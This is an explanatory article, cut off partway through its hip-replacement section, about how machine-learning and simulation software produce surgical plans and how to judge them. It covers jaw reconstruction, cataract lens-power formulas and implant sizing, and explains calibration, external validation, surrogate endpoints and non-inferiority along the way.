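# Machine-learning plans for surgery and catheter procedures, and when operators should follow them

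## How software turns a scan into a plan for an operation

Surgical planning software reads a patient's scans, builds a model of the anatomy and plans the procedure for that patient, including which size of implant to use, where to cut or burn, and in what order to proceed. Eye surgeons use such programs to choose the artificial lens that replaces a cataract. Orthopaedic surgeons use them to size and position joint replacements, and cardiologists use them to choose a stent or a target for ablation, the scarring of heart tissue to stop an abnormal rhythm. Many of these products now use machine learning, in which a program derives its rules from past examples, for anything from one small step to the whole method.

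The operator is the surgeon or cardiologist who carries out the procedure, and a computed plan is the software's proposal for it. In every specialty, operators need to know how to tell whether a computed plan is good, and when to follow one that differs from what they would have chosen. Both depend on how the software produced the plan, because a plan can contain errors that are not visible in the finished picture on the screen.

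### From scan to follow-up

Some patients with a tumour in the lower jaw need a surgeon to remove a length of jawbone and rebuild it with pieces of the fibula, the thin bone of the lower leg. The pieces must fit the gap and heal together.

A surgical plan can go wrong before the scan. In *The Image-to-Intervention Workflow in Orthopaedic Surgery*, Popa, Moldovan and colleagues (2026) follow the chain from diagnosis to outcome and place a checkpoint before any modelling, when the right decision may be not to operate. They describe a shinbone lesion that pathologists first read as chronic inflammation. Until a repeat biopsy showed that it was a rare disease, even a perfect 3D model of the bone would have been used to plan treatment for the wrong condition.

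A CT scan is a stack of slices, and details smaller than the gap between slices can be lost or distorted. In *An exploratory study on the influence of CT slice spacing*, Gryska, Axelsson and colleagues (2026) measured how much this affects cutting guides, the printed plastic jigs that clip onto a bone and steer the saw. They took fine scans of 12 patients' forearm bones, resampled them to coarser spacings, and printed a guide from each version. A surgeon who did not know which spacing each guide came from then fixed the guides to printed bones. The average errors were below 1 degree and 0.2 mm at every spacing, but one guide from the coarsest scans was 4.9 degrees off. The mismatch between guide and bone on the computer explained at most 9% of the variation in how accurately the guides were positioned, so an on-screen check would have been a poor way to find the inaccurate guide.

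Next, software segments the scan, labelling each point as jawbone, tumour, artery and so on. *Artificial Intelligence in Planning for Spine Surgery* (Ali, Bakaes and colleagues, 2025) cites a program that outlines structures of the lower spine in about 2.5 seconds, compared with 240 minutes by hand. Accuracy is harder to measure than speed because people disagree about where an edge lies. The usual measure is the Dice score, the overlap of two outlines divided by their average size, so 1 means a perfect match. Two people who outlined the same jawbones by hand reached 0.94, according to *Automated segmentation of the fibula from CT imaging using two-stepped deep learning*, so a program that scores much higher may just have learned one person's outlining habits.

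Bone is easier to label automatically than liver tumours. For liver scans, *Automated surgical planning with nnU-Net* (2025) reports that automatic labelling found 76.6% of tumours on average, with a median of one false alarm per patient. In clinical use, the same program found three tumours that radiologists had missed. If a tumour is missed at this stage, the later steps treat that spot as healthy tissue.

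The software locates landmarks on the labelled model and measures lengths and angles. An error matters if it puts a measurement on the wrong side of a threshold that the surgeon uses to choose the operation. Suppose the surgeon fills a gap of up to 60 mm with one piece of fibula and a longer gap with two. If the software overestimates the gap by 2 mm, the plan for a 45 mm gap stays the same, but the plan for a 59 mm gap changes from one piece to two.

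**Outcome prediction.** The software then estimates the outcome of a given reconstruction. One method is a patient-specific simulation, often marketed as a digital twin. *Mechanomedicine in digestive surgery* describes the usual steps: build the organ's geometry from the scan, assign stiffness and other properties to the tissue, then simulate the cut or join and calculate where the tissue stretches and where stress concentrates. Much of the simulation rests on assumptions. For example, nobody measures exactly how hard the patient will chew, and a wrong load produces a wrong stress estimate. Popa and colleagues point out that such a model may still rank two options correctly when its absolute numbers are wrong, but that its makers should then claim only the ranking.

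Once software can score one plan, it can search for a better one by scoring many. In *Towards patient-specific optimization for mandibular reconstruction planning based on predicted bone-union propensity* (2026), the surgeon fixes the planes where the diseased jaw will be cut. The software varies the remaining angles and lengths, and for each candidate it builds the virtual reconstruction, refines the mesh and runs the simulation again. If the score leaves something out, such as where dental implants will later have to go, the top-scoring plan can be poor in that respect. A search over hundreds of candidates also tends to favour plans that the simulation scores too highly.

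The software then displays the result, usually as a 3D picture. If it shows only the highest-scoring plan, the operator cannot tell whether the second-best scored almost the same, or whether the position of the tumour's edge was uncertain. *The robotic PIANO*, a review of robotic surgery, argues that every automated function should come with a statement of its uncertainty, the conditions it needs and its known ways of failing.

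Printing a surgical guide adds little error, on average 0.09 to 0.31 mm depending on the method. Seating the guide is riskier because soft tissue can get in the way, or the surgeon may have already trimmed the surface the guide was meant to grip. Sometimes the team drops part of the plan. At the single centre described in *B-onic Platform*, surgeons changed the plan during the operation in 11 of 308 cases, mostly early on and because of incomplete imaging or unexpected anatomy.

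Small errors add up between the scan and the cut. Popa and colleagues work through a case in which segmentation shifts the target by 1.0 mm in the same direction each time. Aligning the scan with the patient adds a random error with a standard deviation of 0.8 mm, and seating the guide adds another with a standard deviation of 1.2 mm. These two errors are independent, so their combined standard deviation is √(0.8² + 1.2²) = 1.44 mm. With a tolerance of ±2 mm, 73.7% of cuts land within it, well below the 95% set as acceptable. Removing the constant 1.0 mm shift would raise the figure only to about 83%.

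**Follow-up.** Laying a scan taken after surgery over the plan shows whether the bone is where the plan put it. If it isn't, the execution went wrong. If it is and the patient still does badly, the plan or the decision to operate is suspect. Many hospitals never make this comparison, and most clinical studies could not show which kind of failure occurred. Barbilian, Moga and colleagues (2026) note in *Patient-Specific Implant Design* that every patient in an outcome study of made-to-measure implants receives the product of a whole pipeline, so a good result does not show which step was responsible.

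### Picture, prediction and recommendation

Products stop at different points in the chain. For the jaw patient, one program might measure the tumour as 31 mm long, which a pathologist can check with a ruler once the specimen is out. Another might predict an 85% chance of the bone healing under a certain plan, which takes a few hundred similar patients to check. A third might recommend two segments of fibula with cuts at given angles. A recommendation is the hardest to check, since nobody sees how the same patient would have fared with a different plan. Even a sound prediction of how patients do after a procedure does not show the effect of choosing that procedure over another.

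Turning a prediction into a recommendation also requires a value judgement. *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions* (Van Calster, Collins and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with ADNEX, a model that estimates before surgery the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant. Experts often recommend the more extensive operation when the probability is 10% or higher. That threshold means accepting up to nine extensive operations on women with benign tumours for each one on a woman with cancer. Clinicians from different countries put the right threshold between 5% and 40%, so a woman with an estimated risk of 20% would get the more extensive operation from some of them and the less extensive one from others.

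### Outcomes, imitation and physics

Developers have three main ways to produce these outputs, and a plan deserves trust for different reasons depending on which they used.

Some programs learn from patients' outcomes. *The Integration of Artificial Intelligence into Robotic Cancer Surgery* (Leszczyńska, Obuchowicz and colleagues, 2025) describes one, trained on data from more than 8,500 men who had robotic prostate surgery, that predicts continence and erectile function a year after the operation. Training on outcomes comes closest to what patients care about, but it is slow because somebody has to follow the patients up. The records also cover only operations that surgeons chose to do, on people they thought suitable.

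Other programs learn to imitate surgeons. In *Artificial Intelligence Based Patient-Specific Preoperative Planning Algorithm for Total Knee Arthroplasty*, Lambrechts, Wirix-Speetjens and colleagues (2022) collected 5,409 knee replacement plans, both as the manufacturer's default and as corrected by one of 39 surgeons. They trained a separate model for each surgeon to predict the corrected version. The models' plans would have needed 3.76 corrections on average, down from 7.13 for the default plans, and the size of the thighbone component was "correct" in 82.2% of cases, up from 68.4%.

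Here, "correct" means matching the surgeon's choice, and the calculation did not include patients' pain or walking. Matching the surgeon is a reasonable aim for a study meant to save planning time (its lead author works at Materialise, which makes planning software), but it cannot show that the knees turned out better. Surgeons also disagree on the best position for a knee implant, so faithfully imitating 39 surgeons will reproduce each one's preferences. Researchers in jaw surgery have met the same problem. *Predictive 3D Modeling of Orthognathic Surgery Outcomes Using Machine Learning Algorithms*, a review, discusses whether the algorithms just reproduce the average surgeon's pattern.

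Physics simulation does not need past plans, because its equations come from mechanics. The system might use machine learning only to label the scan at the start. It can handle anatomy unlike that in any earlier case, as long as the segmentation is accurate and the assumed tissue properties are about right. Its errors come from those assumed properties, so more training data for the labelling step will not correct them.

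Commercial products combine these methods. One package may label the scan with a neural network, simulate with ordinary mechanics, and fill in a starting position copied from past surgeons, yet be advertised as "AI" throughout. The advertising does not always match the regulatory documents. In *Levels of autonomy in FDA-cleared surgical robots*, Lee, Baker and colleagues (2024) looked at 49 robots cleared for sale by the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Two had machine learning in their FDA documents. Manufacturers advertised it on their websites for three more, but the FDA summaries for those robots did not mention it.

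### Five terms for reading the evidence

*Discrimination* is a model's ability to rank patients by risk. Suppose a model gave risks of 30% and 10% to two patients who had a complication, and 20%, 8% and 5% to three who did not. There are six ways to pair a patient from the first group with one from the second, and in five of them the patient with the complication had the higher risk. The model's score, called the c statistic or AUC, is therefore 5/6, or 0.83; random ranking would score 0.5 on average. The score depends only on the order of the risks, not their size. Van Calster and colleagues observe that dividing every ADNEX risk by 100 would not change its score, but would put even women almost certain to have cancer below the threshold for the larger operation.

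Checking a model's *calibration*, or how closely its predicted risks match actual event rates, can reveal that fault. Of 200 patients given a 10% risk, about 20 should have the event; if 40 do, the model has predicted half the actual risk. A model can be poorly calibrated even if it ranks patients well. In *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024) tested a model of death within 30 days of a heart attack on 38,642 patients. It ranked them well, with a score of 0.81, and its predicted risks were accurate up to 15% but too high above 20%. This matters for a planning tool because high-risk patients are often the ones whose treatment depends on the predicted risk.

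*External validation* means testing a finished model, unchanged, on patients from hospitals or periods that supplied none of its training data. Suppose a model scores 0.85 at the hospital that built it and 0.70 at another with older patients and a different scanner. A third hospital should judge the model by the second score. Testing the model on a random 300 of the first hospital's 1,000 patients, set aside before training, is not external validation, though *Preoperative Prediction of Difficult Laparoscopic Cholecystectomy*, a review of models for gallbladder surgery, warns that some authors call it that.

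A *surrogate endpoint* is a measure used in place of how the patient fares. For example, software might put the new jawbone within 2 mm of the plan in 90 of 100 patients, against 70 of 100 without it, while 85 in each group can eat solid food a year later. The software would have improved the surrogate, placement accuracy, without helping more patients eat solid food. Popa and colleagues cite a similar result in knee ligament surgery, where printed guides placed the bone tunnels more accurately without a measurable gain in short-term function.

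*Non-inferiority* is a finding that a method is not worse than its comparator by more than a margin fixed in advance. Suppose the margin is 4 percentage points, and complications occur in 11% of patients with computed plans and 10% with ordinary ones. With about 1,150 patients in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from 1.5 points better to 3.5 points worse, which is within the margin, so the computed plan is non-inferior. With 450 in each group, the same rates give an interval from 3 points better to 5 worse, which exceeds the margin, so the trial does not show non-inferiority. Even the larger trial leaves open the possibility that the computed plan is 3.5 points worse, so it matters a great deal who chose the margin and why.

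### How far a plan binds the operator

In the loosest use of a computed plan, the operator looks at it and then plans the case alone. More often, the operator starts from the computed plan and edits it. Lambrechts and colleagues cite a study in which surgeons changed 91.1% of 45 default knee plans, and another in which the corrections took eight minutes on average. *Software-based concordance analysis of a predictive surgical planning model*, on robot-assisted knee replacement, likewise treats the computed plan as a first proposal that the surgeon reviews and adjusts.

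A surgeon has less freedom to depart from a plan once it has been made into a physical object. A printed guide fits the bone in one position, and a made-to-measure implant fits one cut. The surgeon can still put either aside, but must then improvise. Some robots carry out the plan themselves. Lee, Baker and colleagues grade robots from level 1, under the surgeon's continuous control, to level 5, fully autonomous. Of the 49 systems they graded, 42 were at level 1 and none was above level 3. The three at level 3 make plans for individual patients, one for milling bone, one for taking prostate samples and one for harvesting hair follicles. The surgeon supervises the bone-milling robot while it cuts. With all three, the surgeon must first review the plan and decide whether to go ahead, so the law still treats the choice as the surgeon's.

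Deference means acting on the computed plan when one's own judgement would have chosen otherwise, and an override is a decision to depart from the plan. A surgeon who wanted a size 5 implant and follows a plan that proposes size 5 is not deferring. Counting edits doesn't measure deference or overrides very well, because a surgeon who changes little may have excellent plans to work with, or may have stopped checking them, a habit known as automation bias.

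### Use in 2026

Lists of authorised devices give the clearest count of what is on the market, but they do not show how many clinicians use a product or whether it works, according to *Growth, Specialty Distribution, and Regulatory Pathways of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*. In *Mapping the AI-Enabled Medical Device Landscape in Australia and the United States*, Rowe, Stubbs and Rowe (2026) sorted the 1,357 AI listings that the FDA had published by January 2026. They put 104 (7.7%) under treatment planning and support, which includes radiotherapy planning and surgical navigation but not software that only outlines anatomy. In *FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence Medical Devices in Orthopaedic Surgery*, Lee, Jay and colleagues (2026) found 70 cleared orthopaedic devices, 42.9% of them for the spine and 20% for the hip or knee. Planning was the main use. Only 8.6% of the devices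 had gone through a prospective clinical trial, and 22.8% had no clinical testing at all. Day-to-day use is concentrated in busy joint replacement and spine centres, according to *Artificial intelligence and robotic technologies redefining precision and personalization in orthopedic surgery*. Robots are still rare in spine surgery. The neurosurgeon Michael Fehlings told Peregrin (2026), in *AI Is "Rewiring" Neurosurgery Through Clinical Decision Support*, that surgeons in North America place fewer than 5% of pedicle screws, which anchor rods in the spine, with robotic help. Research on AI for custom bone implants has barely reached the clinic. Barbilian and colleagues found 639 studies of these implants, of which 36 used AI and two used it for a real patient, though AI programs screened the studies with no human check.

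## Choosing the lens in cataract surgery

In cataract surgery, the computed plan can be a single number, the power of the replacement lens. A cataract is a clouding of the eye's natural lens. The surgeon breaks up the cloudy lens with ultrasound, removes the pieces through a cut less than 3 mm wide, and slides a folded plastic lens into the thin capsule that held the old one. The plastic lens has a fixed power, which is how strongly it bends light, measured in dioptres (D). Most models come in steps of half a dioptre, and the surgeon has to choose the power before operating. A patient who gets the wrong power will need glasses they had hoped to do without, or occasionally a second operation to exchange the lens.

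The right lens power depends on the length of the eye, the strength of the cornea (the clear front window, which does most of the focusing) and how far behind the cornea the new lens ends up. An optical scanner measures the first two in seconds, but nobody can measure the third before surgery, because the natural lens, four or five millimetres thick, still fills the space, and the much thinner implant settles only as the emptied capsule shrinks around it. Even programs that trace individual rays through the eye have to estimate this position from past cases, as *The Castrop formula for calculation of toric intraocular lenses* points out. In *Accuracy of the O Formula Based on OCT and Ray-Tracing*, Mori, Goto and colleagues (2026) scanned 325 eyes a month after surgery. The implants sat 4.15 mm behind the cornea on average, with a range of 3.38 to 5.02 mm.

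### What half a millimetre costs

The simplest optical formula treats the cornea and the implant as two infinitely thin lenses:

P = 1336/(AL − ELP) − 1336/(1336/K − ELP)

- P is the implant power, in dioptres, that gives sharp distance vision without glasses.
- AL is the axial length, the distance in millimetres from the front of the cornea to the retina.
- K is the power of the cornea in dioptres.
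- ELP is the effective lens position, the distance in millimetres from the cornea to the implant.
- 1336 is the refractive index of the fluid in the eye, 1.336, multiplied by 1,000 because the distances are in millimetres.

The first term is how strongly light leaving the implant must converge to focus on the retina. The second is how strongly the cornea has made the light converge by the time it reaches the implant. The implant has to supply the difference.

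For an eye 23.5 mm long with a cornea of 43.5 D and an implant expected to sit at 5.0 mm, the first term is 1336/(23.5 − 5.0) = 72.22. The second is 1336/(1336/43.5 − 5.0) = 51.96. The eye therefore needs a lens of 72.22 − 51.96 = 20.26, or about 20.3 D. If the implant sits at 5.5 mm instead, the terms become 74.22 and 52.99, and the eye needs about 21.2 D, almost a dioptre more. A patient who had received the 20.3 D lens would then be about 0.65 D long-sighted, because a change in power at the implant has a smaller effect at the spectacles.

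An error in predicting where the lens will settle matters much more in a short eye than in a long one. With the same cornea, moving the implant from a depth of 5.0 mm to 5.5 mm changes the required power by about 1.7 D in a 21 mm eye but by only 0.3 D in a 28 mm eye. Short eyes are therefore the hardest test of any method for predicting lens position.

### Optical and learned formulas

The older formulas use this kind of optics and differ mainly in how they estimate the lens position. Holladay 1, SRK/T and Hoffer Q, which date from 1988 to 1993, estimate it from axial length and corneal power. Each also has a lens constant, a number that shifts all its predictions up or down to suit a particular implant and surgeon. Surgeons used to choose between them by rule of thumb, using Hoffer Q for short eyes and SRK/T for long ones. Barrett Universal II, from 2010, is now the usual benchmark. It is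 also optical, but it accounts for the thickness of the lenses and uses more measurements.

The American surgeon Warren Hill introduced Hill-RBF in 2016. RBF stands for radial basis function, a function whose value depends only on the distance from a central point. The program places many of these central points among the measurements of past eyes and predicts the result for a new eye from a weighted sum in which the nearest points count most. It does this without optical calculations or an estimate of the lens position. According to the Hill-RBF Calculator website, version 2 drew on 12,419 cases, and version 3, released in December 2020, uses eight inputs, including the patient's sex.

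Most other learned formulas are hybrids that combine machine learning with optics. *A Review of Intraocular Lens Power Calculation Formulas Based on Artificial Intelligence* lists five hybrids, among them Kane and PEARL-DGS, and three purely data-driven formulas (Hill-RBF, Karmona and Nallasamy). PEARL-DGS keeps a thick-lens optical model and uses machine learning to predict the implant's position, which optics cannot supply. Its developers took eyes with known results, calculated where each implant must have been, and trained the program to predict that position from measurements made before surgery. They used 4,242 implants, according to *Advances in artificial intelligence models and algorithms in the field of optometry*. Kane also starts from optics, but its developer has not published the details. A newer formula for very long eyes, built with the machine-learning method XGBoost, takes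 the Barrett formula's result as an input and corrects it.

### How often the prediction is right

Formulas are unusually easy to compare, because researchers can test any number of them on data from one group of patients. The surgeon implants one lens, and a month later an examiner measures the refraction, meaning the glasses prescription that remains. Researchers give each formula the measurements from before surgery and the power of the implanted lens, then compare its predicted refraction with the measured one. The usual score is the share of eyes within 0.5 D of the prediction.

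Modern formulas score about 80% in ordinary eyes, and their scores are very close. *Innovations in Intraocular Lens Power Calculation*, a 2025 review, describes a comparison of 17 formulas on 595 eyes in which PEARL-DGS scored highest at 81.7%, followed by Hill-RBF and the optical formula EVO, both at 81.5%. *Prediction of Seven Artificial Intelligence-Based Intraocular Lens Power Calculation Formulas* reports that seven formulas that use AI scored between 81% and 86% in 214 slightly long eyes.

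*Predictive Accuracy of Hill-RBF 3.0 Versus Other Intraocular Lens Power Calculation Methods* (Li, Cheung and colleagues, 2026) pooled 28 studies and gives the best estimate of the gain over older formulas. The odds of landing within 0.5 D were 1.08 to 1.11 times as high with Hill-RBF as with four older formulas. If an older formula gets 75 eyes in 100 within range, the odds are 3 to 1. Multiplying by 1.1 makes them 3.3 to 1, or about 77 eyes in 100, a gain of about two. The paper's summary reports significant differences only from older formulas, not from Barrett.

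A wrong lens constant can easily erase a gain that small. In the 325 eyes that Mori and colleagues studied, the 1990 formula SRK/T predicted 76.3% to within 0.5 D, Kane 73.9% and PEARL-DGS only 61.6%. But they ran the newer formulas with a European calculator website's default constant, 118.97, and SRK/T with a constant of 119.33 from another database. Kane's predictions were off by an average of 0.25 D in the long-sighted direction and PEARL-DGS's by 0.39 D, while SRK/T's average error was close to zero. Adjusting the constant removes the average error but not the scatter around it, which was smaller for Kane (standard deviation 0.37 D) than for SRK/T (0.42 D). If the errors follow a bell curve, Kane would have scored about 82% with its average error removed, and SRK/T would have stayed at 76%. That gap is bigger than the pooled studies show, and all the patients had the same surgeon, so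 it may not hold elsewhere.

SRK/T also came first in *Comparative Analysis of Twenty Intraocular Lens Power Calculation Formulas in Medium-Long Eyes* (July 2026), with 98.95% of 95 eyes within 0.5 D of the predicted refraction. No large series comes near that figure, and with so few eyes the ranking could easily change in another sample.

All the formulas are less accurate in **short eyes**, as expected from the arithmetic. *Comparison of IOL power calculation formulas in short eyes* (Kim, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested seven modern formulas with default constants on 124 eyes no longer than 22 mm. Depending on the formula, between 58% and 66% of eyes came within 0.5 D of the predicted refraction, with no significant difference between formulas. Hill-RBF scored 59.7% and Kane 65.3%.

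**Long eyes.** The old formulas perform badly in long eyes, and their errors are mostly in one direction. *Accuracy of New-Generation Intraocular Lens Power Calculation Formulas for Highly Myopic Eyes* (Kinoshita, Goto and colleagues, 2025) compared formulas in 326 Japanese eyes of 26 mm or more. Only 40% of eyes were within 0.5 D of the prediction with Holladay 1, and 45% with Hoffer Q. Patients ended up about half a dioptre more long-sighted than either formula predicted. Kane, which uses machine learning, had an error of 0.51 D or less in three-quarters of the same eyes. Holladay 1, a 1988 formula, was almost as accurate as Kane when used with the Wang–Koch adjustment, a short published equation that corrects the measured length of a long eye before the formula uses it. Its root-mean-square error was then 0.516 D, against 0.512 D for Kane.

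Zhou, Dai and colleagues (2023) found much the same in *The accuracy of intraocular lens power calculation formulas based on artificial intelligence*, which pooled 12 studies with a total of 2,430 long eyes. Learned formulas were more accurate than the uncorrected older ones but not significantly better than Barrett or the corrected older ones. The advantage may be larger in eyes of 30 mm or more, where Hill-RBF 3.0's average error was 0.38 D smaller than that of the older Haigis formula, but the confidence interval was wide (0.02 to 0.74 D).

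It is also unclear whether Hill-RBF works equally well for eyes of every length, as its makers claim. Wan, Lam and colleagues (2019), in *Accuracy and Precision of Intraocular Lens Calculations Using the New Hill-RBF*, found no link between its errors and axial length in 127 long eyes. In the larger Japanese series, which tested a later version, its errors shifted towards short sight as axial length increased.

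Most of these studies leave out eyes with complications or other disease, which can affect accuracy more than the choice of formula does. In pseudoexfoliation, flaky material builds up inside the eye and weakens the fibres that hold the lens capsule in place. In *Intraocular lens power calculations in eyes with pseudoexfoliation syndrome*, Hill-RBF's predictions were within 0.5 D for 62% of 42 affected eyes, compared with 82% of 38 healthy ones. Accuracy dropped similarly with Barrett and SRK/T.

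### Hill-RBF's out-of-bounds warning

A purely data-driven formula has no optical model to use when an eye is unlike any in its data. Hill-RBF has therefore included a warning since its launch, when Healio (2016) reported that the calculator would give an out-of-bounds message if it was "naïve" to the measurements entered. The program checks the inputs in pairs, such as eye length and corneal power, and flags an eye if any pair falls outside the region where past cases gave reliable predictions. Checking pairs can catch rare combinations of measurements that may each be common, such as a long eye with a steep cornea.

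The developers say that about 90% of predictions for unflagged eyes should be within 0.5 D if the surgeon uses the scanner for which they designed the program. CRST Europe's *Hill-RBF Calculator in Clinical Practice* describes a prospective study in which 91% were. One of the study's surgeons told CRST Europe that he had since used the calculator only for unflagged eyes, about 1,000 of them, and guessed that a low single-digit percentage of eyes were flagged. Other surgeons cross-check the result against Barrett or another optical formula, which is sensible whether or not the eye is flagged.

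There is little evidence on whether heeding the warning reduces errors. The closest to a test is a pooled analysis of long eyes by Zhou and colleagues, who treated version 2 of Hill-RBF as two methods, one leaving out the flagged eyes and one including them. Hill-RBF got more eyes within 0.25 D than SRK/T or Haigis only when the analysis left out the flagged eyes. This suggests the flag works as intended, picking out eyes in which the program does worse. But it doesn't show that surgeons should switch formula for those eyes, since the other formulas may do just as badly in them. A direct test would compare Hill-RBF's errors in the flagged eyes alone with those of the formula the surgeon would use instead.

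Version 3 has wider boundaries, and according to the Hill-RBF Calculator website, most of the remaining flags are due to unusual targets, such as deliberately leaving a patient 1.5 D long-sighted. The warning is based only on the eight inputs the surgeon enters. Pseudoexfoliation is not one of them, so an affected eye with ordinary dimensions would not be flagged for it.

Other formulas handle unusual eyes in different ways. *Relative Behavior of Modern Intraocular Lens Power Calculation Formulas* (Rossip, Hastings and colleagues, 2025) compared eight modern formulas on 170 artificial eyes, from 18 to 35 mm long. Four of the authors work for Zeiss, which makes one of the eight. Hill-RBF gave no result at 19 mm or below, and the Zeiss formula gave results only between 19.5 and 31.8 mm. Barrett gave a lens power for every eye, including at lengths where the formulas that gave results differed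 by 3.5 D.

Disagreement between formulas can serve as a warning that doesn't depend on limits set by any one developer. For eyes 22.5 to 28.0 mm long, all eight predictions were within 0.25 D of one another. They differed more for shorter and longer eyes. About 11% of the 10,793 patients in a separate hospital database had eyes outside that range. The comparison also exposed a software bug. In an earlier run, PEARL-DGS's predictions differed increasingly from all the others as eye length increased, and when the researchers showed this to the formula's developer, he found a sign error. He corrected it in December 2023 without changing the formula's name or version number, so a surgeon could not have told from the screen which version had produced an earlier plan.

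### Eyes with earlier corneal surgery

Many people now reaching the age for cataract surgery had laser treatment for short sight decades ago, which can cause two errors in calculating the lens power. The laser flattens the front of the cornea and leaves the back almost unchanged. Standard instruments measure the front and calculate the cornea's power using the usual ratio between the two surfaces, so they overestimate it. An overestimate of 1 D leaves the patient about 1 D long-sighted. In addition, a formula that uses corneal power to estimate the lens position will place the implant too far forward because the cornea is flatter. The formula then gives too weak a lens, which makes the patient more long-sighted.

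Surgeons can correct for this with measurements from before the laser treatment, but many patients no longer have the records. *Premium Intraocular Lens Implantation After Laser Vision Correction*, a 2026 review, generally recommends Barrett True-K, a version of Barrett for such eyes that can work without the old records. It also describes a calculator from the American Society of Cataract and Refractive Surgery that shows the results of several methods together, so outliers are easy to see.

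*Effect of Prior Laser-Assisted In Situ Keratomileusis on the Calibration Accuracy* (2025) found prediction errors in eyes with earlier laser surgery to be non-inferior to those in untreated eyes, which seems to contradict all this. But the non-inferiority margin was 0.5 D, as large as the tolerance surgeons usually use to judge a formula. The study would still have reported non-inferiority if the average error had been nearly half a dioptre greater after laser surgery.

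Results are poorer still after radial keratotomy, an older operation that flattened the cornea with spoke-like cuts. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found Barrett True-K the most accurate in these eyes, while newer AI-based formulas tended to leave patients long-sighted. In one series, PEARL-DGS got 44% of eyes with the flattest corneas within 0.5 D, which the review *Research progress on intraocular lens power calculation in cataract patients* describes as particularly good.

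Surgeons can also measure the eye's focus directly during the operation, after removing the cloudy lens. A 2025 report by the American Academy of Ophthalmology, *Intraoperative Aberrometry versus Preoperative Biometry for Intraocular Lens Power Calculations*, found this more accurate than traditional formulas, whether or not the patient had had earlier corneal surgery, but about as accurate as modern ones.

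### Why this plan is the easiest to check

Surgeons have better reason to trust a lens formula than almost any other computed plan, even though the gain from machine learning is small. The formula gives one number, and an ordinary eye examination shows within weeks how far off it was. That error is also closely related to what the patient cares about, which is how well they see without glasses. The value judgement is left to the patient and surgeon, who decide whether to aim for sharp distance vision or sharp reading vision and enter that target into the formula.

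Surgeons can also use the optics to estimate how the same patient would have fared with a different lens, which is rarely possible with other surgical plans. If a 20 D implant leaves the patient 0.7 D long-sighted, a 21 D implant in the same position would have left them almost exactly on target. Every routine operation therefore tests the formulas the surgeon rejected as well as the one they used, without a randomised trial.

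There are also many operations to learn from. The American Academy of Ophthalmology's *Barrett II Formula Appears Best For 2 Popular IOLs* describes a comparison that used 18,501 cases from a single American health system. CRST's *Accuracy of IOL Power Calculation Formulas* summarises another that used 10,930 eyes from the British National Health Service. The developer of the Kane formula co-wrote the British comparison, but a biased comparison would be fairly easy to spot because there are so many public comparisons of the same formulas.

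An individual surgeon needs far fewer cases. In *Training data size and predication errors*, Tabuchi, Yamauchi and colleagues (2023) used machine learning to refine SRK/T with the records of 4,800 Japanese eyes, then repeated this with progressively smaller samples. About 150 eyes were enough to match the full data for errors within 0.5 D, and about 300 for errors within 0.25 D. A busy surgeon can collect that many in a year. In the Hill-RBF Calculator's *lens constants* list, the developers advise a simpler routine in which surgeons watch their outcomes and change the constant by no more than 0.1 every ten cases. When a patient needs surgery on both eyes, the result from the first can improve the prediction for the second. *Using the First-Eye Back-Calculated Effective Lens Position to Improve Refractive Outcome* cites work in short eyes where correcting the second prediction by half of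 the first eye's error made it more accurate.

A surgeon's own audit is much less useful for judging formulas in rare kinds of eyes. Someone who does 400 operations a year might see only one or two eyes shorter than 20 mm, too few to show whether a formula is reliable at that length. For eyes shorter than 22.5 mm or longer than 28 mm, Rossip and colleagues suggest averaging several modern formulas and telling the patient before surgery that the result is harder to predict.

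## Planning hip and knee replacements

The plan for a cataract operation can be one number, but Lambrechts and colleagues count 14 for a knee replacement: a size, three angles and three positions for each of the two main implants. These numbers depend on one another, so changing one angle can turn a good cutting depth into a bad one. After surgery, no test shows how the knee would have felt with the implant tilted two degrees the other way, so researchers mostly judge hip and knee plans by whether surgeons agreed with them and how close the implants came to the planned position.

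### A hip plan, step by step

To replace a hip, the surgeon removes the ball at the top of the thighbone, presses a metal cup into the socket of the pelvis, and drives a stem carrying a new ball into the hollow of the thighbone. *AI-assisted 3D preoperative planning in primary total hip arthroplasty* (Lu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes 95 of these operations that one surgeon in Fujian, China, planned with a program called AIJOINT. All the hips were difficult because the joint had formed abnormally in 52 patients and an old infection had damaged it in the other 43.

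The program first segments the CT scan with a neural network, separating the thighbone from the pelvis. This is harder in a worn joint, where the two bones may touch. Planning software then needs landmarks to measure from. Points on the pelvis define which way is level, so a misplaced point tilts the frame of reference and changes every cup angle measured from it.

The plan next sets the size of the cup, which usually comes in steps of 2 mm. The cup has to be wide enough to grip the socket, but a larger cup means grinding away more bone. The plan also sets the cup's inclination, which is how steeply its opening tilts, and its anteversion, which is how far the opening turns forwards. If either angle is badly off, the ball is more likely to slip out. Many surgeons aim for the Lewinnek safe zone, which dates from 1978 and allows 30 to 50 degrees of inclination and 5 to 25 degrees of anteversion.

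The stem has to fit the hollow of the thighbone tightly. A stem that is too small can sink, and one that is too big can split the bone. For a 70-year-old woman in the Fujian series, even the smallest stem was too big for the bone on the screen. The surgeon prepared to cut and reshape the thighbone, and did so during the operation.

Leg length depends on both implants. Suppose a patient's leg is 9 mm short. If the plan puts the centre of the new joint 4 mm lower than the old one, the leg gains 4 mm, and the stem and ball must add the other 5 mm. The software also calculates the offset, the sideways distance from the centre of the joint to the shaft of the thighbone, which affects how much leverage the hip muscles have. In the Fujian patients, the median difference in leg length fell from about 10 mm to 1 mm.

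The plan covered bone but not the scar tissue that an old infection leaves around a hip. Patients with old infections lost more blood than the others and had more pain a month later, and two of them had sciatic nerve injuries that had not recovered after two years. Lu and colleagues think scarring and tight tissue explain much of the difference, since the software and implants were the same for everyone.

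### Predicting implant sizes

Before CT planning, surgeons chose implant sizes by templating, or laying outlines of the implants over a flat X-ray. *The accuracy of artificial intelligence in 3D preoperative planning* (Altahtamouni, Salman and colleagues, 2026) pooled eight studies, with 1,371 patients, that compared templating with AI planning from CT scans. The odds of predicting the exact cup size were 3.85 times as high with AI planning (95% confidence interval 2.79 to 5.32), and the odds for the stem were 3.28 times as high (2.56 to 4.22). If templating gets 40 cup sizes in 100 exactly right, an odds ratio of 3.85 means AI planning would get about 72 right.

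That is a big improvement, and the studies agreed fairly well on exact sizes. They agreed much less on how often the cup was within one size, where the confidence interval ran from 1.21 to 10.13. How often AI planning got the cup size exactly right also varied a lot between studies, from 54% to 84%.

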